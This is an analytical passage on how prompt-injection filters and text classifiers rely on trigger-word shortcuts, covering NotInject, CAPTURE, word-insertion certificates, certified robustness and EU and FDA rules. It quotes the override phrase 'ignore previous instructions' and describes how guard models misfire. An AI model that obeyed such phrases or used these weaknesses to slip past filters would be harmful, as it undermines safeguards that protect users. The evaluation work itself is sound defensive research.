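Many attacks in the public training datasets tell the model to "ignore previous instructions" or something similar. The harmless examples are mostly ordinary requests, which use such words less often. A classifier can therefore recognise many attacks by their vocabulary, and the training data contains few harmless texts with "ignore" to correct it. The word is a reasonable clue but not enough by itself. ProtectAIv2, an openly available prompt guard, labelled a harmless question about whether to ignore a code warning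 as an attack, and its attention was concentrated on "ignore".

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, reported this example and built a test set called NotInject to measure the problem:

1. They ranked all words by frequency in a set of harmless prompts, ranked them again in a set of attacks, and looked for words that ranked much higher in the attacks.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed candidates that seemed unrelated to attacks. Three people with security expertise then rated the rest, which left 113 words.
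3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless prompts, of which 113 contain one of these trigger words, 113 contain two and 113 contain three. The researchers checked the prompts by hand.

Differences in rank are a crude way to find suspect words because they can favor rare words over common ones. A word that moves from 9,000th place to 5,000th gains 4,000 places, though it may be rare in both sets, while one that moves from 400th to 10th gains only 390, even if it appears in a large share of attacks. The z-test would avoid this problem, although the later checks probably removed many of the irrelevant words.

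All the prompts in NotInject are harmless, so a filter's accuracy is the share of them it doesn't flag. The last column gives its accuracy on ordinary harmless prompts, averaged over two other datasets.

| Filter | One trigger word | Two | Three | Ordinary harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptGuard | 2.7% | 0% | 0% | 26.8% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 7.1% | 3.5% | 34.1% |
| Fmops | 5.3% | 5.3% | 6.2% | 34.6% |
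| ProtectAIv2 | 76.1% | 47.8% | 46.0% | 86.2% |
| LakeraGuard | 90.3% | 92.9% | 79.6% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 90.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 95.2% |

Li and Liu compare these scores with the 50% expected from random guessing. That comparison isn't very informative, because a filter that never flags anything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 scored nearly 100% but caught only 28% of real attacks.

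The last column gives a more useful comparison. PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops also flagged most ordinary harmless prompts, so trigger words can't be their only problem. Average accuracy on NotInject was 29 points lower than on ordinary prompts for Fmops and 30 points lower for ProtectAIv2. By this measure the two filters are about equally affected, although Fmops scored 6% on NotInject and ProtectAIv2 scored 57%.

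ProtectAIv2's accuracy fell sharply as the number of trigger words increased, but some of the fall may have come from the prompts becoming more technical. The one-word prompts include 58 everyday questions and 16 technical ones, while the three-word prompts include 19 everyday questions and 41 technical ones.

### Retraining with harmless examples

Li and Liu trained their own filter, InjecGuard, and then searched it for shortcuts. They tested every token in its vocabulary on its own and listed those the filter labelled as attacks. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts, each containing one to three of the listed tokens, and retrained the filter with these texts included. The table gives the filter's accuracy at each stage.

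| Training | NotInject | Ordinary harmless prompts | Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public datasets | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| With 435 attacks in formats such as email and CSV added | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Continued training with the new harmless texts | 68.1% | 82.1% | 74.8% |
| Retraining from scratch with the new harmless texts | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Adding a few hundred attacks to the training data made the filter better at detecting attacks but also raised its false alarm rate on NotInject. Adding the harmless texts more than reversed that increase, but only when the researchers retrained the filter from scratch. Continuing to train the existing filter improved its NotInject accuracy by less than four points. A developer who tries to fix a filter with a short round of extra training may therefore leave most of the shortcut in place.

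Using 2,000 harmless texts instead of 1,000 raised accuracy on NotInject to 92.6% but lowered accuracy on attacks to 71.1%. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on the same tests they used to report their results, so the reported scores are probably a little too high.

A more serious concern is that GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training texts and the test texts from the same prompt. InjecGuard may have learned to recognise the style of GPT-4o-mini's harmless sentences as well as to rely less on trigger words. On difficult harmless texts from another source, the new training texts raised accuracy only from 87.9% to 91.2%. Accuracy had less room to improve there, but the gain on NotInject may still overstate how much the filter would improve in use.

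### CAPTURE

*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) tested filters on harmless prompts for six kinds of assistant. GPT-4o wrote each prompt as an ordinary request, a transition containing trigger words from NotInject, and another harmless instruction. One example is a question about how Python functions work, followed by "Also, once that's obeyed" and a request for a demonstration. The table gives the false alarm rates.

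| Filter | Stocks | Films | Python | Travel | Covid | Shopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAIv2 | 48.8% | 43.3% | 27.1% | 82.3% | 43.3% | 61.3% |
| InjecGuard | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 24.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Deepset | 83.1% | 70.8% | 100% | 16.9% | 79.8% | 62.2% |
| Fmops | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.8% | 9.4% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 3.1% |

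InjecGuard's results would mean that the retraining had failed severely, but they are hard to believe. In the five domains where it flagged nearly all the harmless prompts, it also missed at least 98% of the attacks. Kholkar and Ahuja had put trigger words into the harmless prompts and had GPT-4o reword the attacks to avoid them, so a filter that relied entirely on trigger words could produce this pattern. But the same filter flagged only 19% of the NotInject prompts with three trigger words, which counts against that explanation. Someone may instead have swapped the two labels when reading the filter's output in those domains.

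Fmops's results are equally odd. It flagged nothing in CAPTURE, not even the attacks, but it flagged about 94% of NotInject. Kholkar and Ahuja call its false alarm rate of zero on CAPTURE unreliable because it missed every attack, but they don't explain the contrast with NotInject. Until someone repeats these tests, the figures for ProtectAIv2 and GPT-4o are safer to use.

Even reliable false alarm rates from CAPTURE wouldn't isolate the effect of the trigger words. Its harmless prompts have the same structure as an attack, with a change of direction followed by a new instruction. There is no version of these prompts without the trigger words, so a filter could be reacting to the structure alone.

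Kholkar and Ahuja also trained their own filters on prompts from the same process. These filters had false alarm rates of 0% to 2.1% in the three CAPTURE domains they tested, but 21% on NotInject, where InjecGuard's rate was 13%. Their low rates on CAPTURE may therefore not carry over to harmless texts that differ from their training data.

### Plain, trigger and control prompts

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe a design that would isolate the effect of a word. It uses three versions of each harmless prompt:

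- the plain prompt
- the prompt with a trigger word such as "sudo" or "override" inserted
- the prompt with a random technical term inserted, of similar length and the same part of speech

This is an insertion test with a matched control.

The paper's results instead compare ordinary harmless prompts from two datasets, PINT and WildGuard, with the 113 NotInject prompts that each contain three trigger words. The two groups also differ in topic and author. Li and colleagues write that matched control words did not raise rejections, but they give no figures for the control prompts. Their abstract attributes an increase of up to 50% to inserting a single trigger word, although each NotInject prompt in this comparison contains three.

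Another experiment is more informative because it compares the NotInject prompts with the same prompts without the trigger words. The gap and the fall are in percentage points, and the last column is the fall divided by the gap.

| Filter | Plain prompts rejected | Trigger prompts rejected | Gap | Rejected after removal | Fall after removal | Fall as share of gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
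| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 40.1 | 23.8% | 30.1 | 75% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 49.4 | 47.7% | 10.9 | 22% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 4.1 | 1.7% | 9.8 | 239% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 21.4 | 78.7% | 8.0 | 37% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 21.7 | 86.7% | 0.9 | 4% |

The trigger words explain about three quarters of the gap for ProtectAIv2 but less than a quarter for LakeraGuard, which has the largest gap. For Deepset, removing the words changed the result for about one prompt in 113. PromptGuard2 has the smallest gap, but removing the words cut its false alarms on these prompts from 13 to 2. The size of the gap is therefore a misleading guide to which filters depend on trigger words.

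The gap depends heavily on which plain prompts are used. Li and Liu report that ProtectAIv2 flagged 2.8% of the harmless prompts in PINT and 24.8% of those in WildGuard. The 13.8% in the table matches the average of these two rates. If WildGuard were the only comparison, the gap would be 29 points, and removing the trigger words would close all of it.

LakeraGuard's rates were 0.8% on PINT, which comes from the filter's own developer, and 17.4% on WildGuard. The filter still rejected 47.7% of the NotInject prompts without their trigger words, so something else about these prompts must contribute to the rejections. About a quarter of the prompts are in languages such as Chinese and Russian, and many of the others are technical.

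Removing words is an imperfect test too. If the broken sentences make a filter more likely to reject a prompt, the trigger words will seem less important than they are. Removing any three words might also lower the rejection rate, which would make the trigger words seem too important. Li and colleagues could have checked for this by removing three ordinary words from the same prompts, but they report no such control.

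Li and Liu had also tested LakeraGuard on the same 113 prompts in 2024 and found a false alarm rate of 20.4%, not the 58.5% that Li and colleagues reported. LakeraGuard is a commercial service, so its developer may have changed it between the tests, or the two teams may have used different settings. The plain-prompt rates for LakeraGuard and three other filters match Li and Liu's to within 0.1 points, so Li and colleagues may have reused the older figures. If they did, LakeraGuard's 49-point gap compares a plain-prompt rate from 2024 with a later rate on the 113 prompts. With both figures from 2024, the gap would be 11 points.

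Li and colleagues also asked language models trained to resist prompt injection whether each prompt was an attack. Before this training, Llama 3 flagged 2.2% of the plain prompts and 7.1% of the trigger prompts. After training with a method called SecAlign, it flagged none of the plain prompts but 15.9% of the trigger prompts. Mistral, trained with the same method, flagged none of the trigger prompts. The same kind of training did not give the two models the same shortcut, which was also true of BERT and RoBERTa in the UNMASK experiments.

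These defences can also fail on harmless text for reasons unrelated to any word, and a search for trigger words would miss such failures. When Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt, the SecAlign version of Mistral failed to give a recognisable answer to 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second. Without SecAlign training, Mistral failed on fewer than 3% in either position. The researchers count every missing answer as a refusal, although the model may have ignored some of the questions.

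## What test results can support in a certificate

Two teams got very different false alarm rates for LakeraGuard on the same 113 prompts, and it is unclear why. Someone who signs a certificate can avoid this kind of confusion by writing down exactly what they tested and how. Here is what the company with the review classifier might write, with invented numbers:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Classifier | Version 3.2, with its weights fixed before the test |
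| Intended use | Sorting English reviews of household goods sent to the company's website |
| Words and phrases | All 30,000 tokens in the vocabulary, 400 names that the tokenizer splits, and 600 phrases from counts of the training data |
| Exempt words | 212 words such as "excellent", which can change the correct label and need a separate test |
| Base inputs | 4,500 reviews that the classifier labels "negative", drawn at random from those received in September and October 2026 |
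| Edit | Put the word or phrase at the start of the review |
| Controls | 20 words with no suspected link to a label, which flip 2% of the reviews on average |
| Threshold | Fewer than 4% of the reviews flip to "positive", with 95% confidence for all words at once |
| Result | All passed except "honestly", so staff read every review that contains it |

The company can state that no listed word or phrase, except "honestly" and the exempt words, flips the classifier's prediction on 4% or more of such reviews when placed at the start. It can't state that the classifier has no shortcuts, or that these words would be harmless at the end of a review or in a news article.

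### How many inputs a test needs

Suppose a word flips the classifier's prediction on a share p of the inputs that the certificate covers. If a tester draws n of these inputs at random, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a flip rate of 1% and 300 inputs, this chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A tester who sees no flips in 300 inputs can state with 95% confidence that the flip rate is at most 1%. For other sample sizes with no flips, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is close to 3.

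A few flips raise the limit quickly. These are the highest flip rates compatible with each result, at 95% confidence:

| Flips observed | 300 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 1.7% |

These limits hold for one word. If all 30,000 tokens in a vocabulary had a flip rate of 1%, about 1,470 of them would show no flips in 300 inputs. To make a statement about every token at once, the tester can use the Bonferroni correction again and divide the 5% error rate by 30,000. The number of inputs needed per token is then

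ln(30,000 / 0.05) / 0.01 = 13.3 / 0.01 = 1,330

Testing every token on 1,330 inputs takes 40 million runs of the classifier, or five and a half hours at 2,000 runs a second. The correction works even if the tester uses the same 1,330 inputs for every token.

A longer list requires only slightly more inputs per word. With 300,000 words and phrases, each needs about 1,560 inputs, though the total number of runs grows more than tenfold. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% multiplies both the inputs per word and the total runs by ten. A shortlist of 100 suspect words needs only 760 inputs per word, but the certificate covers only those 100 words. If the tester chose them because they did badly in an earlier search, the test must use inputs that were not part of that search.

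### How many flips to accept

A rule that allows no flips would fail almost any classifier, because some inputs are so close to the boundary between two labels that nearly any added word changes their label. If a harmless word flips 2% of reviews this way, the chance that it flips none of 1,330 is about two in a trillion.

The threshold must therefore be above the control rate, which means the test requires more runs. Suppose ordinary words flip 2% of reviews and the company wants to show that every listed word flips fewer than 4%. It needs roughly 4,500 inputs per word for nearly all the harmless words to pass. For the 31,000 words and phrases in the example, that is 140 million runs, or 19 hours. Even then, about 30 harmless words would fail by chance, and the company would have to retest them on new inputs.

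Comparing a single suspect with a control on the same inputs is more precise. Suppose the company will accept a flip rate up to two percentage points above the control's. In 1,000 reviews, "honestly" flips 20 that the control doesn't, and the control flips 7 that "honestly" doesn't. The difference is 1.3 points, with a standard error of √(20 + 7 − 13²/1,000) / 1,000, or 0.52 points. The upper 95% limit is 1.3 + 1.645 × 0.52, or about 2.2 points, so the classifier has not passed. If the rates stayed the same in 4,000 reviews, the limit would fall to 1.7 points and the classifier would pass.

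A certificate should rest on evidence that an effect is small, not on a failure to detect one. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no effect unless the data show otherwise, so a small sample makes a real effect easier to miss. For example, one UNMASK pattern counted as unused largely because only 27 pairs were available.

The company has to decide how large an effect is acceptable, because statistics can't determine this. It should set the threshold before it sees any results. Weighting the excess flip rate by the word's frequency, as when ranking the results of a vocabulary search, treats all errors as interchangeable. If a rare word is the name of a minority, members of that group may bear nearly all of the errors, so a separate limit for each word is fairer. Frequency also matters little for a prompt guard or spam filter, because an attacker can choose the word.

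### Which inputs the limit covers

The calculation assumes that the tester drew the inputs at random from the data the certificate names. Suppose the tester drew only film reviews and found a flip rate of at most 1%, but the company uses the classifier on a mixture of 90% film reviews and 10% news. The test gives no information about the news items, so the word might flip the prediction on all of them. The flip rate on the mixture could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

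For out-of-distribution use, the tester needs inputs from the new source, though they can be unlabelled, so this kind of evidence can't support a certificate for "any new data". The inputs also need to be reasonably independent, because 300 sentences from ten documents contain much less information than 300 sentences from 300 documents. A flip rate is an average, so it can hide a group of inputs that behave differently, much as average accuracy hid the subset that Salaudeen and colleagues found in CivilComments.

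### Mathematical guarantees

Some researchers use proof instead of sampling. They usually specify permitted replacements for each word, such as near-synonyms, and try to prove that no combination of them changes the classifier's label for a given text. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) uses interval bound propagation to prove that permitted word replacements can't change a classifier's label. The method calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could take. Suppose a simple classifier adds up one number per word and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. In "I enjoyed this film", "enjoyed" counts 1.0 and its permitted replacements count 0.6 to 1.2. "Film" counts −0.1 and its replacements count −0.2 to 0.1. The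 other words count zero and have no replacements. Every permitted version totals between 0.4 and 1.3, so the label is always "positive".

In a real network, the method passes such intervals from layer to layer, and they become too wide. If one unit outputs a number x between 0 and 1, another outputs −x, and the next layer adds them, the sum is always 0. The intervals allow anything from −1 to 1 because they don't record that the second output is always the negative of the first. This error grows with depth. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found the intervals for BERT too loose to use.

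Training a network to keep its intervals narrow helps, but it can lower accuracy on unedited text. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) report the newest results in *S-GBT*. They penalise both how steeply a network's output changes with its input and how quickly that steepness changes. They tested small CNNs and BiLSTMs, two older types of network, on film reviews and on questions sorted by topic. The table gives accuracy on unedited texts.

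| Network and data | Ordinary training | Interval bounds | S-GBT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN, film reviews | 89.7% | 81.7% | 79.4% |
| BiLSTM, film reviews | 89.1% | 77.6% | 88.4% |
| CNN, question topics | 72.6% | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| BiLSTM, question topics | 74.7% | 54.3% | 66.4% |

The loss in accuracy ranges from less than one point to 20 points, depending partly on the edits and models involved. For example, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) reported that classifiers verified against character and synonym substitutions were about as accurate as ordinarily trained ones.

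Bouri and colleagues report "certified robust accuracy" of up to 90.7% for their method, S-GBT. This figure is the share of correctly classified texts that kept the correct label when an attack program searched for harmful synonyms. It doesn't measure how many texts are proven safe, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack exists. The network with the 90.7% score was right on 63.3% of unedited texts, so it withstood the attack on about 57% of all texts. The best rival method scored 67.3%. That score may have been calculated over all texts, because every rival's score is below its own accuracy on unedited text, while most S-GBT scores are above theirs. If so, S-GBT did worse than the best rival when both are measured over all texts.

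Their formula for the guarantee also limits the change in output to a term for steepness plus a term for curvature, and the curvature term can only loosen the guarantee. Suppose the steepness is never above 2, the curvature is never above 1, and a replacement moves the input by 0.3. The formula gives a limit of 2 × 0.3 + ½ × 1 × 0.3² = 0.645, but the limit on steepness alone already keeps the change to at most 0.6. Penalising curvature may still make the network more stable in practice.

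Random smoothing avoids intervals and works with any classifier. As *CluCERT* (2025) defines it, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of a text, randomly masks some words in each copy and replaces them with similar ones, and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. A simpler version, which only hides words, is enough to see how a proof can work. Suppose each word has a 90% chance of being hidden, and the classifier labels 75% of the copies "positive". Replacing one word affects only the 10% of copies where it is visible, so at least 65% remain "positive". Replacing two words affects 1 − 0.9², or 19%, which leaves at least 56%. Replacing three affects 27%, which could leave less than half, so the proof covers two replacements. (The 75% is itself an estimate from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.)

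*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB film reviews and 90.58% on Yelp business reviews. It also reports that as SAFER, an earlier smoothing method, became more robust, its accuracy on unedited text fell from 96% to 82%.

A guarantee that swapping synonyms won't change the label doesn't rule out a shortcut the classifier has learned. Suppose the simple classifier above gives "Spielberg" a value of 5, and the name has no permitted replacements. In "Spielberg's film bored me", "bored" and its replacements have values between −1.3 and −0.7. The total is always between 3.5 and 4.4, so the method proves that the classifier will give the wrong label whichever permitted replacements are used. In an admiring review, the name pushes the total further from zero and makes the proof easier. The shortcut could therefore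 raise certified accuracy on data where the name usually appears with praise.

Most of these guarantees also don't cover inserting a word. Bouri and colleagues limit theirs to edits that preserve the text's length. The hiding method comes closer to supporting a certificate because its proof allows any replacement word, including "honestly". When the predicted label has a clear lead, the proof limits how much one replacement word can affect the prediction. But it doesn't show that the label was correct, and it covers only the smoothed classifier, which works with a tenth of the words.

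### What regulators ask for

Neither the EU's AI Act nor US guidance on medical devices requires anyone to test individual words.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy and how they measured it. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and, where appropriate, providers must protect them against manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. An insertion test would be relevant evidence for several of these requirements, but the article doesn't set a sample size or a threshold.

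Many text classifiers, such as most that sort film reviews, fall outside Article 15 because their use isn't high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses credit as examples of high-risk uses, so Article 15 would cover a classifier that reads CVs.

The requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. One reason it gives is that the technical standards meant to help providers comply are late. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and kept the Act's core requirements, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

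Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that starts selling a CV classifier in early 2027 may therefore never have to meet Article 15 for that version. It is unclear whether retraining the classifier to remove a shortcut would count as a significant change.

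The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including some that use AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes the shortcut problem more directly than Article 15 does. It gives the example of skin photographs in which all the cancers appear next to a ruler, and warns that the problem is hard to notice if the validation data have the same flaw. For a classifier that reads medical notes, the equivalent of the ruler might be the name of a cancer hospital.

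The guidance recommends that test data come from different clinical sites than the training data, and suggests at least three sites in different parts of the US may be appropriate. It also recommends reporting results for subgroups, confidence intervals for all performance estimates, and, depending on the risk, tests of how the model handles foreseeable changes in its inputs. These recommendations are sensible, but new sites help detect a shortcut only if they don't share it. If doctors everywhere put a ruler next to suspicious moles, a model that relies on the ruler will do well at all three sites. An insertion test could reveal that reliance, because it doesn't require finding a site where doctors don't do this.

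This guidance is a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027. The FDA (2026) has also asked for comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI, so its advice on classifiers built on generative models may change.

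A company can therefore meet the official requirements without looking for single-word shortcuts. If it wants a certificate to cover them, it has to set its own standard.

### After a failed test

The quickest response is to restrict the classifier's use. The company can send texts containing the word to a human reviewer, as in the example certificate, or withdraw approval for the kinds of data where the word is common. Human review is practical for a word in 0.1% of inputs but expensive for one in 20%. It also misses texts that contain only related words, such as "Islam" when the rule covers only "Muslims".

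Repair takes longer but may keep the classifier usable. The developer can add training texts in which the word appears equally often with each label, or pairs of texts that differ in the word but share a label. Retraining from scratch with these texts will probably work better than continued training, as it did for Li and Liu's filter. If that is too expensive, the developer can retrain only the last layer on balanced groups, although this left more than a third of the average effect in the UNMASK experiments.

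After a developer repairs a classifier, the company has to repeat the whole test, including the words that passed before, because training can weaken one shortcut and strengthen another. The retest also needs new inputs, because the developer has seen the old ones and may have tuned the repair to them. Under the FDA draft, manufacturers should similarly keep test data away from the model's developers and not adjust the model in light of the results.

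Testing a repair on new words matters as much as testing it on new inputs. Suppose 40 actors' names each flip the classifier's prediction on about 15% of reviews. The developer uses 20 of the names in the repair and sets the other 20 aside. If the flip rate falls to 2% for the first group but only to 12% for the second, the classifier has mostly learned to ignore 20 particular names, and the names of actors who become famous next year will cause the same problem. If the rate falls to 2% for both groups, the repair probably works for actors' names in general.

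Repeated attempts also make a word that exceeds the limit more likely to pass by chance. A word whose flip rate is just above the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. Over five independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises to as much as 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The company can correct for this by deciding in advance how many attempts it will allow and dividing the 5% among them. With five attempts, a test that permits no flips needs about 460 inputs instead of 300 to support a limit of 1%. The certificate should also list the failed attempts.

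Medical device makers can already agree on such a plan with their regulator before the first failure. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes that a manufacturer specifies in advance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new marketing application each time. Other developers could likewise write down the repair data, the retest and the threshold before they know which words will fail.

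### False confidence

A certificate based on word tests could be harmful if people take it as evidence that the classifier has no shortcuts of any kind. Adding one word to a comment hardly changes its register, so the classifier that Zhou and colleagues trained on formal and casual comments might well pass an insertion test on every token.

A classifier that relies on style or topic might do better on the test than a sound classifier, because it depends less on individual words, which tends to lower its flip rates. A company that chooses between two classifiers by their flip rates may therefore choose the one with the broader shortcut. Repair can have the same effect, since training until every word passes can push the classifier toward features that nobody tests.

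Defenders of word tests can reply that a failure is informative even if a pass is not. A classifier that labels complaints "positive" because they contain "honestly" has a fault, and the test needs only some computing time to find it. They can also point out that the certificate lists what the company tested, so a careful reader won't mistake it for a general approval.

The first part of this reply is convincing, and it supports using word tests to reject classifiers. The second part depends on careful reading, but people will consult the certificate mostly to see whether the classifier passed. Word tests alone should therefore not be enough for approval.

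The most useful addition is a set of labelled texts from the new source. A loss as large as the register classifier's 59 points would be obvious from 50 texts, but smaller losses require more. With 500, an accuracy of 92% has a standard error of 1.2 points, so a three-point drop would be only just detectable. To test for style directly, the company can have a language model rewrite texts in another register and then back, as Reber and colleagues did for other properties, and compare the classifier's outputs on the two rewrites. Someone still has to decide which sources and styles to test.
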